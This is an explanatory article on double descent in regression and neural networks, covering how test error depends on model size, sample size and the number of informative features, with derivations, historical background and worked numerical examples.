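# Double descent and model size relative to the number of informative features

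## Features, model size and the double-descent curve

Double descent is a pattern in which a predictive model's error on new data falls as the model grows, then climbs to a peak, then falls again. It appears in methods ranging from linear regression to deep neural networks. It attracted attention because it runs against the standard statistical advice to stop enlarging a model once the first fall has ended. That advice came from a reasonable worry that if a model has more capacity than the problem needs, the extra capacity will fit noise. How far the worry is justified depends a good deal on what the extra capacity consists of.

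### Features and errors

A feature is a number computed from the input that a model can use for prediction. In a table of past sales used to predict house prices, each row is a house, and the columns that describe it hold its features. These features come with the data. In a neural network, the hidden units, which sit between input and output, compute further features, and the output layer takes a weighted sum of them.

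Floor area is an informative feature because the price depends on it. A second, less accurate measurement of floor area is redundant because it is a noisier copy of information already in the table. It still has some use, since a suitable average of the two measurements is closer to the true area than either is alone. A column of random numbers is irrelevant, meaning statistically unrelated to the price. In any finite table, however, the random numbers will correlate slightly with the prices by chance, so ordinary regression will give them a nonzero coefficient.

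An informative feature can be a single column or a weighted sum of several. For example, if price depends only on floor area plus a tenth of the garden area, that sum carries all the information about price. Mathematicians call such a weighted sum a direction in the input space.

Training error is the model's average error on the rows used to fit it. Test error is its average error on new rows from the same source, and theorists often call its expected value the risk. For squared error, test error splits into parts. Imagine collecting many tables of the same size and fitting the same kind of model to each. For any one house the predictions will scatter. Their spread is the variance, and the gap between their average and the true expected price is the bias. Then

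$$\text{expected test error} = \sigma^2 + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance},$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise, the part of the price that no feature could predict. A model that omits floor area suffers from bias. A model that includes the random column pays in variance. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the variance of the predictable part of the answer with σ².

### Sample size, model size and informative dimension

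The sample size n is the number of training examples. Model size, which researchers also call "width", is the number of fitted features p in a linear model and the number of hidden units m in a network. The informative dimension s is the number of features or directions that the true answer depends on.

Experimenters know n and the model size, but they usually don't know s for real data. Much of the research therefore uses artificial data, often with a teacher network generating the answers that a student network has to learn. Notation also varies between papers. Some authors write p for the number of examples and N for the number of features, while others write n for examples and N for features.

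The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which the model can fit the training data exactly. In linear regression it lies at p = n, where there are n equations and n unknown coefficients. A model beyond the threshold is overparameterised. Some authors instead call a network overparameterised when it has more hidden units than the true function needs, which compares model size with s, not n.

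### The U-shaped curve and the second descent

In the classical picture, the curve of test error against model size is U-shaped. Very small models underfit because they lack the features to follow the real pattern, so bias dominates. Larger models have less bias but more variance. Beyond a certain size, the added variance outweighs the reduction in bias, and test error rises even though training error keeps falling. In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) quote the textbook corollary that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

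The double-descent curve extends the U-shaped test error curve to larger models. Test error rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where small changes in the data can produce very large changes in the fit, then falls again as model size increases. Training error reaches zero at the threshold and remains zero in larger models.

The right-hand side of the curve depends on the fitting method, because beyond the threshold infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For example, if the training data is a single sale with a price of 2 and a floor area of 1 recorded twice, in convenient units, the coefficient pairs (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all give the right price. Their sums of squares are 4, 34 and 2, so (1, 1) is the minimum-norm solution, and it gives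 both measurements equal weight.

Gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients in small steps that lower the training error, reaches this minimum-norm solution without an explicit constraint if it starts from zero on a least-squares problem. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives the short proof. Every step adds a weighted sum of the training rows, so the coefficients stay in the space that those rows span, and only one exact fit lies in that space. The proof needs a linear model and a sufficiently small step size. It is much harder to determine which solution gradient descent reaches in networks that learn their own features.

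The main alternative to an exact fit is ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients b to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - x_i^{T}b)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p} b_j^2 .$$

The second sum, multiplied by λ, is the ridge penalty. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution, which is why the latter is called "ridgeless". Weight decay, a closely related method used in network training, shrinks every weight a little at each step. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, showed that in a linear network an infinitesimal penalty already selects the smallest exact fit, while a larger one can also stop the network from fitting some of the noise. The best penalty strength in their model was the noise variance divided by the average squared weight of the teacher. The double-descent peak depends on the fitting method as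 well as the model. Hastie and colleagues found that a well-tuned penalty lowers the test error of minimum-norm regression at every model size, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, note that the double-descent shape then disappears.

The depth of the second descent varies. Belkin and colleagues fitted a classifier to 10,000 images of handwritten digits using random Fourier features, which are fixed, random, wave-like functions of the pixels. Only the output coefficients had to be learned. With 10,000 features, the classifier had no predictive ability. With many more, it beat the best small model, and the limit of infinitely many features did better still. Hastie and colleagues describe an opposite case, in which the features are uncorrelated and equally variable and the model always contains everything the answer depends on. The lowest test error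 then always occurs at a model size below the threshold. In the limit of very large p, the model predicts no better than one that sets every coefficient to zero.

Bias behaves differently in the two cases. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* repeats the common account that bias falls steadily as parameters are added, while variance rises and then falls. This holds when new features add signal the model lacked. When the model already contains all the signal, Hastie and colleagues show that bias grows past the threshold, because n training rows cover a shrinking share of a p-dimensional space. Variance falls past the threshold in both cases. These results are consistent with the decomposition of test error into bias and variance, which is an identity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that double descent does not imply that larger models always generalise better.

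### Where the peak sits

The double-descent peak in test error occurs at the interpolation threshold, not where the number of features p equals the number of informative features s. In linear regression, the threshold is p = n, where n is the number of training examples.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu worked out a case that separates the two numbers. There are 40 training examples and 100 candidate features, all independent and normally distributed. The squared true coefficients sum to 1, the noise variance is 1/25, and the analyst adds features in random order. Their formula gives these average test errors:

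| Features fitted (p) | Average test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 39 to 41 | infinite |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

The formula depends on the true coefficients only through their sum of squares. If that sum is fixed, the average curve is the same for any number of informative features s from 1 to 100, and its peak stays at 40 features. The curve has no first descent because features chosen at random add too little signal to offset the variance they introduce. The order in which features are added does affect the best model size. If the analyst knew which features were most useful and added those first, the lowest error would come with fewer than 40 features, but the error at 40 would still be infinite.

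The same formula also applies in the opposite case, with few informative features and plenty of data. Suppose s = 5 and n = 100, and the model includes the five informative features before any irrelevant ones. At p = 5 the test error exceeds the unavoidable noise by about 0.05σ². The excess grows to roughly σ² at p = 50 and 10σ² at p = 90. Beyond p = s, each extra feature adds variance without reducing bias. The number of informative features therefore influences the bottom of the U, but the peak is 95 features later, at p = 100.

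The peak also appears in experiments on real data. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) fitted random features to 629 images of digits and to 199 records from a breast-tumour dataset, after corrupting 20% of the labels. In both cases, test error peaked when the number of features p equalled the number of examples. At the peaks, the models misclassified 88% of the digits and 47% of the tumours, close to the 90% and 50% expected from random guessing. A small ridge penalty removed both peaks. Changing the number of features a model uses can also move the peak, without any change to the data. *Learning Curves for Noisy Heterogeneous Feature-Subsampled Ridge Ensembles* analyses linear models that use only some of the available features, and finds that the error diverges when n equals the number of features used, regardless of how many are available.

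In a trained network the threshold is harder to identify, because each hidden unit has many adjustable weights. Belkin and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 4,000 digit images and observed the threshold where the number of parameters was close to the number of training images times the number of output classes, or 40,000. With 784 pixels and ten classes, each hidden unit accounts for 795 parameters, so a network about 50 units wide was enough to fit all 4,000 images. By the same rule, the threshold for a dataset with a million images and a thousand classes is about a billion parameters. Many image networks of the time had fewer, which put them on the classical side of the curve despite their size.

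### History

Statisticians had asked how large a regression should be well before anyone spoke of double descent. Breiman and Freedman (1983), in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*, found that the best number of variables is a small fraction of the number of data points. Their analysis stopped at p = n, where there are as many variables as data points, so it did not cover the larger models beyond the peak.

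Physicists studying simple neural networks reached the far side of the peak a few years later. *A brief prehistory of double descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the first demonstration to 1989, when Vallet, Cailton and Refregier trained classifiers on artificial data with the minimum-norm solution, then usually called the pseudo-inverse. They held the model fixed and varied the number of training examples, n, which produces the same peak. As n rises towards the number of features, p, more data makes the model worse. In a companion paper, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning* (1989), they linked the failure to the spread of the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, which reflects how unevenly the training examples vary in different directions. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for very large models in particular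 settings, that the error falls as soon as n/p moves away from 1. Loog and colleagues also describe a 1998 experiment by Skurichina and Duin, in which adding random features improved a classifier exactly at the peak. By 2000 Duin had plotted error against the number of features on real data and got curves much like the modern ones.

Neural network researchers took longer to take any of this into account. In 1992 Geman and colleagues reported that widening a network lowers bias and raises variance, consistent with the U-shaped curve. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) notes a growing number of experiments in which wider networks generalised better than narrower ones. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues combined both observations in a single curve, named it double descent, and showed it in random-feature models, two-layer networks and random forests. They suggested that earlier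 researchers had missed it because statisticians mostly used small, fixed sets of features, and because regularisation and early stopping (halting training once test error stops improving) flatten the peak. Loog and colleagues replied that researchers had not overlooked the peak in minimum-norm regression, but agreed that the results for networks and forests went significantly further.

Later in 2019, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same curve in modern deep networks, for image classification with noisy labels and for machine translation (*Deep Double Descent*). According to Huang and Deng's *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), mathematicians can now characterise the curve rigorously in linear regression, random-feature models and kernel methods, but a complete account for nonlinear deep networks "remains elusive".

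## Why test error peaks when the model can just fit the data

In linear regression, test error peaks at p = n because the fit divides by small numbers. Least squares estimates a feature's coefficient by comparing how much the labels differ with how much the feature differs across training examples. If the feature barely varies, a small error in the labels becomes a large error in the coefficient. At the interpolation threshold, there is almost always some combination of features that barely varies across the training examples, and the model has to use it to match every label.

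An example with two houses and two features shows the effect. Suppose that price depends only on floor area, with a coefficient of 1, and that both houses have a floor area of 1. One garden is 0.1 larger than average and the other is 0.1 smaller. Noise raises the first price to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.9. The only coefficients that fit both prices exactly are 1 for floor area and 1 for garden area, although the garden coefficient should be 0. For a new house with a garden 1 unit larger than average, the prediction is wrong by 1, which is ten times the noise in either training price. If the gardens had differed from the average by only 0.01, the garden coefficient would have been 10.

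### Small singular values

In the general case, the matrix X has one row for each of the n training examples and one column for each of the p features. Its singular value decomposition gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in feature space. Each direction has a singular value d, which measures how widely the training examples spread along it, and a vector u, which gives each example's relative position along it. In the example above, the directions are the two features, with singular values of about 1.41 and 0.14.

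Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, use this decomposition to trace the peak to its source. They write each label as the prediction of the best possible linear model plus a residual e, which is whatever that model misses. Up to the threshold, the fitted model's prediction for a new input x differs from the best model's prediction by

$$\sum_{r} \frac{1}{d_r}\,(x\cdot v_r)\,(u_r\cdot e).$$

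Each term is a product, so test error becomes very large only when three conditions hold in the same direction: the training examples have a small but nonzero spread along it, the residuals line up with it, and new inputs have a component along it.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on three public datasets, covering Californian house prices, diabetes and life expectancy. They kept the features fixed and varied n, and test error spiked at n = p in all four cases. They then removed the conditions one at a time. They discarded all singular values below a cut-off, projected the new inputs onto the leading directions of the training data, or replaced the labels with the predictions of a linear model fitted to the whole dataset, which left no residuals. Each change removed the peak in every dataset, although a 2024 version of the tutorial, ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent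 Demystified*, reports only that the spike "is diminished or disappears entirely" after the first two. In that version, they also moved the residuals towards the directions with the smallest singular values, which raised test error by one to three orders of magnitude without changing training error.

Small singular values are most likely at the threshold, where n = p. The first training example covers one direction. The second usually points partly along the first, so it has a smaller component in a new direction. When the pth example is added, only one dimension is left uncovered, and the smallest singular value will be small unless that example has a large component along it. Further examples add spread in every direction, so the smallest singular value rises again.

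The same thing happens when n is fixed and the model grows. Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2024) prove in *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition* that adding a column to X never raises the smallest nonzero singular value if the column is linearly independent of the others, and never lowers that value if the column is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix with n rows has at most n linearly independent columns, so for typical data the switch from the first case to the second comes at p = n. When the features are independent standard normal variables and p is larger than n, the expected smallest singular value is at least √p − √n. This bound is zero at p = n and 10 with 100 examples and 400 features.

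### Smaller coefficients past the threshold

Adding age as a third feature shows why variance then falls. Suppose one of the two houses is 1 unit older than average and the other 1 unit newer. The minimum-norm solution now fits the noise almost entirely through age, with a coefficient of about 0.099, and the garden coefficient drops from 1 to about 0.0099. For a new house that is 1 unit above average in both garden area and age, the prediction is wrong by 0.11. The model still fits the noise exactly, but small coefficients suffice because it relies mainly on age, in which the training houses differ widely. With more features, the model can spread the fit across them, and the coefficients shrink further. Schaeffer and colleagues show this by fitting up to 200 polynomials to points from a wavy curve. Near the threshold, the fitted curve swings wildly between the points, and with many more polynomials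 the swings subside.

Smaller coefficients can also make predictions worse. If the true garden coefficient were 1, the same prices, 1.1 and 0.9, would have arisen without noise. The two-feature fit would then have been exactly right, and the three-feature fit would have missed nearly all of the garden's effect. In the general formula, this error is a second term, the bias discussed earlier, which is present only when p exceeds n. The 2024 tutorial uses this term to explain why its models predicted life expectancy poorly past the threshold but did well on the other datasets.

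Researchers have disagreed about whether bias also diverges at the peak. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, attribute the disagreement to non-standard definitions of bias and variance. Using the standard definitions, they find that only the variance diverges, both in linear regression and in networks with fixed random hidden units.

### Peaks without label noise

The residual e contains everything that the best linear model misses. Its sources include random noise in the labels, a curved relationship that no weighted sum of the features can follow, and informative features that the model leaves out. If an omitted feature is independent of the included ones, its effect is indistinguishable from noise given only the included features.

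Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, give a formula for a simple case. The inputs have D independent, equally variable dimensions, and the model sees only p randomly chosen directions among them. If β holds the true coefficients, the model behaves as though the noise variance were

$$\sigma^2 + \left(1-\frac{p}{D}\right)\sum_{j=1}^{D}\beta_j^2 .$$

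The same expression applies to the earlier example with 40 training examples and 100 candidate features in random order. At p = 40, label noise contributes 0.04 and the omitted signal contributes 0.6, or fifteen times as much. The peak would therefore be infinite even with noiseless labels. In Rocks and Mehta's description of the general effect, models "interpret signal as noise". If the model instead includes all s informative features before any others, nothing is omitted once p reaches s. When s ≤ n and the labels are noiseless, the fit at p = n then recovers the true coefficients and there is no peak. The number of informative features therefore helps determine whether there is any noise or omitted signal to amplify.

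Transtrum and colleagues, whose work appeared in *Physical Review Research* in 2025, build a full account of double descent on this idea. They borrow the term "aliasing" from signal processing, where a tone too high for the sampling rate looks identical to a lower one at the sampled moments. In regression, a feature outside the model can likewise resemble a combination of the modelled features on the n training examples, though not elsewhere. If the matrix Z holds the unmodelled features, with true coefficients γ, and θ holds the true coefficients of the modelled ones, the fitted coefficients are

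$$\hat b = X^{+}X\,\theta + X^{+}Z\,\gamma ,$$

where X⁺, the pseudo-inverse, is the matrix that turns labels into minimum-norm coefficients. They count label noise as part of the unmodelled signal. The error in the coefficients then has three parts. The signal missing from the model, γ, can only shrink as the model grows. The part of θ that the training data cannot determine is usually zero up to the threshold and can only grow after it. The aliasing term X⁺Zγ inherits the small singular values of X, so it produces the peak.

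This account also covers curves with no peak at p = n, or with several peaks elsewhere. The discrete Fourier transform fits exactly as many waves as there are data points, so p = n, yet engineers routinely use it on noisy signals. With evenly spaced samples, its columns are perpendicular and equally long, so no singular value is small. Transtrum and colleagues also modelled the energy of platinum–copper alloys, using 600 training examples. When they added features in random order, they got the standard double-descent curve, with the lowest error in the largest models. They then used the order materials scientists prefer, starting with short-range interactions between pairs of atoms. The curve now had several peaks, at points where new columns stopped being independent of earlier ones, and there was no visible effect at p = n. The best model was a small one, and it beat the best model from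 the random order, so prior knowledge of which features matter helped more here than extra capacity.

*Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2026) reports the same mechanism in an engineering problem. Reduced-order models describe a large system, such as the temperature of the whole ocean surface, as a weighted sum of a few patterns called modes. Engineers estimate the weights from a small number of sensors, so the number of sensors corresponds to n and the number of modes to p. Klishin and colleagues used 100 modes to reconstruct weekly sea-surface temperatures at 44,219 locations. With 100 sensors, the error was about ten times the normal variability of the data when the sensors were carefully placed, and more than a hundred times when they were randomly placed.

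The researchers attribute the peak to a "pathological signal" (sensor noise or modes left out of the model) entering an "amplifier" (the inversion of a matrix with very small eigenvalues). When they removed both the noise and the omitted modes from the data, 100 well-placed sensors gave a perfect reconstruction. One set of random sensors produced an early spike at 24 because a single sensor sat where the modelled modes barely vary. Engineers often use exactly as many sensors as modes, since that is the smallest number that makes the equations solvable, but the study suggests that this may be the worst choice. For the ocean data, about 80 sensors did better than 100 without a penalty.

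### Removing the peak with a ridge penalty

A ridge penalty of strength λ replaces the amplifying factor 1/d in the error formula with d/(d² + nλ), which barely changes it for large singular values but greatly reduces it for small ones. In the example with two houses and two features, a penalty of λ = 0.09 cuts the spurious garden coefficient from 1 to 0.1, while the correct coefficient for floor area falls only from 1 to 0.92. Transtrum and colleagues show that the amplification can never exceed 1/√(nλ), whatever the size of the model.

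Nakkiran and colleagues prove a stronger result for their random-direction model with normally distributed inputs. If the analyst chooses the best λ for each model size, expected test error never rises as p grows. The proof holds for any true coefficients and any finite n, p and D, whereas most earlier results applied only in the limit of very large models and datasets. In experiments, tuned penalties removed the peak for random features fitted to 500 images of clothing. They also made the test error curve largely monotonic for five-layer convolutional networks trained to sort images into 100 classes. The best penalty varied with network size, so a researcher who fixes λ and varies the width may still see a peak.

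The theorem doesn't cover a model that grows by adding irrelevant features, because each random direction in it carries, on average, an equal share of the signal. Tuning the penalty in ridge regression also doesn't guarantee that more data never raises test error. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a two-feature problem in which one feature has noiseless labels and the other very noisy ones. Moving from one training example to two raises the expected test error slightly, from under 8.157 to over 8.179, because the same penalty applies to both features. In practice, the strength of the penalty only needs to be roughly right. Klishin and colleagues found that too weak a penalty left a peak near 100 sensors, while too strong a penalty gave a smooth curve with somewhat higher error throughout.

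### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

If a change in the fitting method can remove the peak, the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity. In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argued that the published curves for regression, decision trees and boosting do not contradict the classical U-shaped curve. In their view, one kind of complexity increases along each curve up to the peak, and a different kind increases after it.

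The switch is easiest to see in trees. A decision tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples, so Belkin and colleagues grew one tree as large as possible and then averaged over more and more trees. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the numbers of leaves and trees separately. Test error followed a U or levelled off as they added leaves with the number of trees fixed, and it fell and then levelled off as they added trees with the number of leaves fixed. In the original experiment, the second descent began exactly where Belkin and colleagues switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

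Curth and colleagues prove that in linear regression, once the number of features p exceeds the number of training examples n, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step uses the singular value decomposition to compress the p features into n combinations, without using the labels. The second step fits an ordinary regression to those combinations. Up to p = n, each new feature adds a coefficient to fit. After that, the number of fitted coefficients stays at n, and new features only change the combinations.

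One experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of fitted combinations of features separately from the number of excess features. Test error fell and then rose as combinations were added, but fell steadily as excess features were added. Switching from adding combinations to adding excess features at 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 combinations could move the peak or remove it. Switching back and forth produced several peaks, some in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

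To put all these models on one scale, Curth and colleagues define an effective number of parameters. Each method predicts by taking a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights w₁(x), …, wₙ(x) that depend on the new input x. Their measure is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = n \times \text{average over new inputs of } \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)^2 .$$

A method that averages the labels of the k most similar training examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so with n training examples its effective number of parameters is n/k. For ordinary regression with p parameters, below the threshold where p equals n, the formula gives p if the average runs over the training inputs. Past the threshold it gives n on those inputs, however large the model, because each prediction reproduces its own label. On new inputs, the effective number falls as p grows beyond n. Plotting test error against this number folded the second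 descent back and made the curves U-shaped.

The distinction between new and training inputs may also help explain why statisticians missed the second descent. In much of classical theory, they measured error on new labels for the training inputs. By that measure, once a model fits the training data exactly, making it larger doesn't reduce its error.

The fold is less surprising given the formula for the peak. In linear regression, the sum of squared weights equals the sum of (x·vᵣ)²/dᵣ² over all directions. Multiplying this sum by σ² gives the variance that label noise adds to the prediction. The effective number of parameters is therefore a rescaled version of this variance, and it grows as the small singular values shrink. Curth and colleagues have good grounds for saying that the second descent doesn't show greater complexity, in the classical sense, reducing error. But their measure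 doesn't change the result for someone choosing how many features to use. In their regression experiments, test error kept falling as raw model size grew to several times n.

Curth and colleagues also leave deep networks out of their analysis. Excess features aren't guaranteed to help, because the compression step keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most, whether or not those directions help predict the answer. They note that this usually works in practice. It fails when the informative directions are among those in which the inputs vary least.

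## Exact test error when only some features matter

When all features have equal variance, the minimum-norm solution is not biased towards any of them. Belkin, Hsu and Xu derived an exact formula for the test error in this case, for any sample size and any model size. The formula shows how the error changes as a model runs out of informative features to add and includes more irrelevant ones.

### The formula

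The D candidate features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The answer is the sum of each feature times its true coefficient βⱼ, plus noise with variance σ². The s informative features are those with nonzero coefficients. Because the features are independent and have variance 1, feature j contributes βⱼ² to the answer's variance.

The analyst chooses p features without looking at the data and fits them to n training examples by least squares, taking the minimum-norm solution past the threshold. Let A be the sum of βⱼ² over the fitted features (the included signal) and B the sum over the features left out (the omitted signal). The expected test error is then

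$$
\begin{cases}
(B+\sigma^2)\left(1+\dfrac{p}{n-p-1}\right) & \text{if } p\le n-2,\\[2ex]
\infty & \text{if } n-1\le p\le n+1,\\[1ex]
A\left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right)+(B+\sigma^2)\left(1+\dfrac{n}{p-n-1}\right) & \text{if } p\ge n+2.
\end{cases}
$$

B + σ² is the part of the answer that the fitted features cannot predict, so the error can never be lower than this. The fraction inside the same bracket, the amplification, measures how strongly that unpredictable part disturbs the fitted coefficients. The term A(1 − n/p), which appears only past the threshold, is signal that the model has the right features for but does not recover.

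Any single dataset with p = n gives a finite error, but very large errors are common enough to make the average in the middle line infinite.

### Where the terms come from

Past the threshold, the derivation starts by splitting the fitted coefficients into X⁺Xβ + X⁺η, as Transtrum and colleagues do. Here β holds the true coefficients of the fitted features, and η is the noise plus the effects of the omitted features. The matrix X⁺X projects onto the space spanned by the n training rows, so the fit keeps the part of β in that space, loses the rest, and adds an error X⁺η that also lies in that space.

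The lost part and the added error are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared length of the total coefficient error is the sum of their squared lengths. Since every feature has variance 1, this sum is also the extra test error.

The fit loses part of the signal because the training rows span only n of the p dimensions. With independent normal features, this n-dimensional space is equally likely to have any orientation. When p perpendicular unit vectors are projected onto it, the squared lengths of the projections always sum to n, so by symmetry each vector keeps n/p of its squared length on average. The fit therefore keeps, on average, nA/p of the included signal and loses A(1 − n/p).

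*Amplified noise.* The expected squared length of X⁺η is (B + σ²) times a sum of n terms, one for each training example. Each term is the average of 1/L, where L is the squared length of the part of that example's row that is perpendicular to the other n − 1 rows. That part has p − n + 1 dimensions, so L is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal variables. The average of 1/L is therefore 1/(p − n − 1), and the sum is n/(p − n − 1). When p is n or n + 1, L is close to zero often enough that the average of 1/L is infinite. This is the effect of small singular values, described in terms of rows.

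Below the threshold, the training rows span all p dimensions, so the fit loses no signal. Applying the same argument to the columns gives an amplification of p/(n − p − 1).

*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) describes the lost signal as "bleeding" into other features. Suppose there are 40 noiseless examples and 400 features, and only one feature matters, with a coefficient of 1. The minimum-norm fit gives that feature a coefficient of about 0.1, because n/p is 0.1. The other 399 features receive small false coefficients whose squares sum to about 0.09. The model loses about 0.9 of the signal, 0.81 from the shrunken coefficient and 0.09 from the false ones.

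Writing r² for the total signal A + B, the formula past the threshold can be rearranged as

$$
r^2+\sigma^2-\frac{nA}{p}+\frac{n(B+\sigma^2)}{p-n-1}.
$$

The first two terms are the error of a model with no features. The third is the recovered signal, which is n times A/p, the average squared coefficient among the fitted features. A new feature therefore increases the recovered signal only if its squared coefficient is larger than the average of those already in the model.

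### A worked example

Suppose there are 40 training examples, a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. The analyst adds s equally useful features first and irrelevant ones afterwards. The formula gives these test errors:

| Features fitted (p) | s = 20 | s = 45 | s = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.040 | 1.040 | 1.040 |
| 10 | 0.726 | 1.100 | 1.331 |
| 20 | 0.082 | 1.222 | 1.929 |
| 30 | 0.173 | 1.618 | 3.857 |
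| 39 to 41 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 45 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 8.990 |
| 51 | 0.416 | 0.416 | 3.980 |
| 100 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.206 |
| 200 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 400 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Limit of very large p | 1.040 | 1.040 | 1.040 |

The columns agree once the model contains all the signal, because the formula depends on the coefficients only through A and B.

With 20 informative features, the best model contains exactly those 20 (p = s), and its error of 0.082 is about twice the noise variance. The error descends a second time once p exceeds n, but the lowest point of that descent, at p = 51, is five times as high as the first minimum.

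With 200 informative features, the error starts rising with the first feature added. Below the threshold, adding a feature lowers the error only if its squared coefficient exceeds (B + σ²)/(n − p − 1). For the first feature this minimum is 1.04/39, or about 0.027, but each feature's squared coefficient is only 0.005. Past the threshold, the error falls until the model contains all 200 features. The recovered signal stays at 0.2 throughout this descent, because every fitted feature is equally useful. The error falls only because the model omits less signal and amplifies the omitted signal less. Even the best model recovers only a fifth of the signal, since 40 examples cover only 40 of the 200 informative dimensions.

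With 45 informative features, adding six irrelevant ones cuts the test error from 0.551 to 0.416. The lost signal rises from 0.11 to 0.22, but the amplified noise falls from 0.40 to 0.16. As with age in the two-house example, the extra features let the model fit the noise with smaller coefficients.

A simple rule covers all three columns. Once the model includes all the signal, A equals r² and B is zero. Differentiating the formula with respect to p then shows that more features raise the error when

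$$
\frac{p-n-1}{p}>\frac{\sigma}{r}.
$$

The right-hand side is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the signal, or 0.2 in the example. The two sides are equal at p = (n + 1)/(1 − σ/r), which is 51.25. Adding irrelevant features therefore lowers the test error of a model that is past the threshold but has fewer than 51 features, and raises that of a larger one. For very large n and p, Hastie and colleagues give the same turning point as p/n = √SNR/(√SNR − 1), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. An SNR of 25 gives p = 1.25n. If the noise variance is at least as large as the signal variance, there is no turning point, and the error falls towards that of the model with no features but never reaches it.

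Comparing the minima on both sides of the peak gives the best model size for any s in this example. The best size is s when s is at most 35 or at least 51. When s is from 36 to 50, the best size is 51, so the best model includes some irrelevant features. Irrelevant features therefore help only when the number of informative features is close to the number of training examples.

This benefit also depends on fitting the noise exactly. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Data coarse graining can improve model performance*, extend the equal-scale formula to ridge regression in the limit of very large n and p. The best penalty in their model is

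$$
\lambda=\frac{B+\sigma^2}{nA/p}.
$$

This matches Krogh and Hertz's rule, with omitted signal counted as noise and a factor of n because the training loss is averaged. With the proportions of the s = 45 example, the best penalty gives a test error of about 0.28 at p = 45 and 0.35 at p = 51. Both errors are lower than those of the unpenalised fits, but the six irrelevant features now make the model worse. They helped in the unpenalised case by partly regularising the model, which a penalty does better.

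Irrelevant features help more if the goal is to estimate the true coefficients. Hellkvist, Özçelikkale and Ahlén (2022), in *Estimation under Model Misspecification with Fake Features*, derive an exact formula for the error in the coefficients of the informative features alone. Unlike prediction error, this error excludes the false coefficients on irrelevant features. In the s = 45 example, it falls from 0.51 with no irrelevant features to 0.33 with nine. Hellkvist and colleagues suggest that a model may learn the parameters of the underlying system even when its predictions are poor.

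### Random order and best-first order

The worked example assumes that the analyst can tell informative features from irrelevant ones. If the analyst adds features in random order instead, the average squared coefficient in the model stays at r²/D for every model size, so the recovered signal is constant on average past the threshold. As p grows beyond the threshold, the omitted signal and the amplification both shrink, so the expected error keeps falling until p = D.

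Whether that final point is the best on the curve depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. When D is larger than n + 1, the error rises from p = 0 to the threshold, so the only rival to using every feature is using none. Using every feature recovers nr²/D of the signal and adds nσ²/(D − n − 1) of amplified noise. It is therefore the better choice when

$$
\frac{r^2}{\sigma^2}>\frac{D}{D-n-1}.
$$

With 40 examples and 100 candidate features, the signal-to-noise ratio has to exceed 1.69. With 1,000 candidates, it only has to exceed 1.04.

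The random-order curve averages over possible choices of features, and the error can vary widely between those choices. Suppose only one of the 100 candidates is informative, with the same total signal and noise as before. A random choice of 20 features leaves it out four times in five. The error is 2.13 when it is left out and 0.08 when it is included, for an average of 1.72. Belkin, Hsu and Xu prove a bound on how far the included signal can be from its average. The bound is tight when many features each carry a little of the signal and loose when a few carry most of it. The advice to include as many features as possible is therefore most reliable when there are many weak features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu give image and speech recognition as examples.

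They contrast this with best-first order, which they call "prescient", where the analyst adds features from the largest coefficient to the smallest. In their example, the squared coefficients are proportional to 1/j², so the second feature is a quarter as useful as the first. There are again 40 examples and 100 features, with a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. The lowest error is 0.119, at p = 14, because the fifteenth feature's squared coefficient of 0.0027 is just below the hurdle of 0.0030. Past the peak, the error falls to a second minimum of 0.440 at p = 53 and then climbs to 0.667 at p = 100. Random order ends at the same 0.667, since both models then contain all 100 features. This is the lowest error for random order, but it is more than five times the best-first minimum.

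Adding the most useful features first doesn't always make a small model best. The worked example with s = 200 also uses this order, and its best model has 200 features for 40 examples. In the 1/j² example, test error is lowest below the threshold because a few features carry most of the signal.

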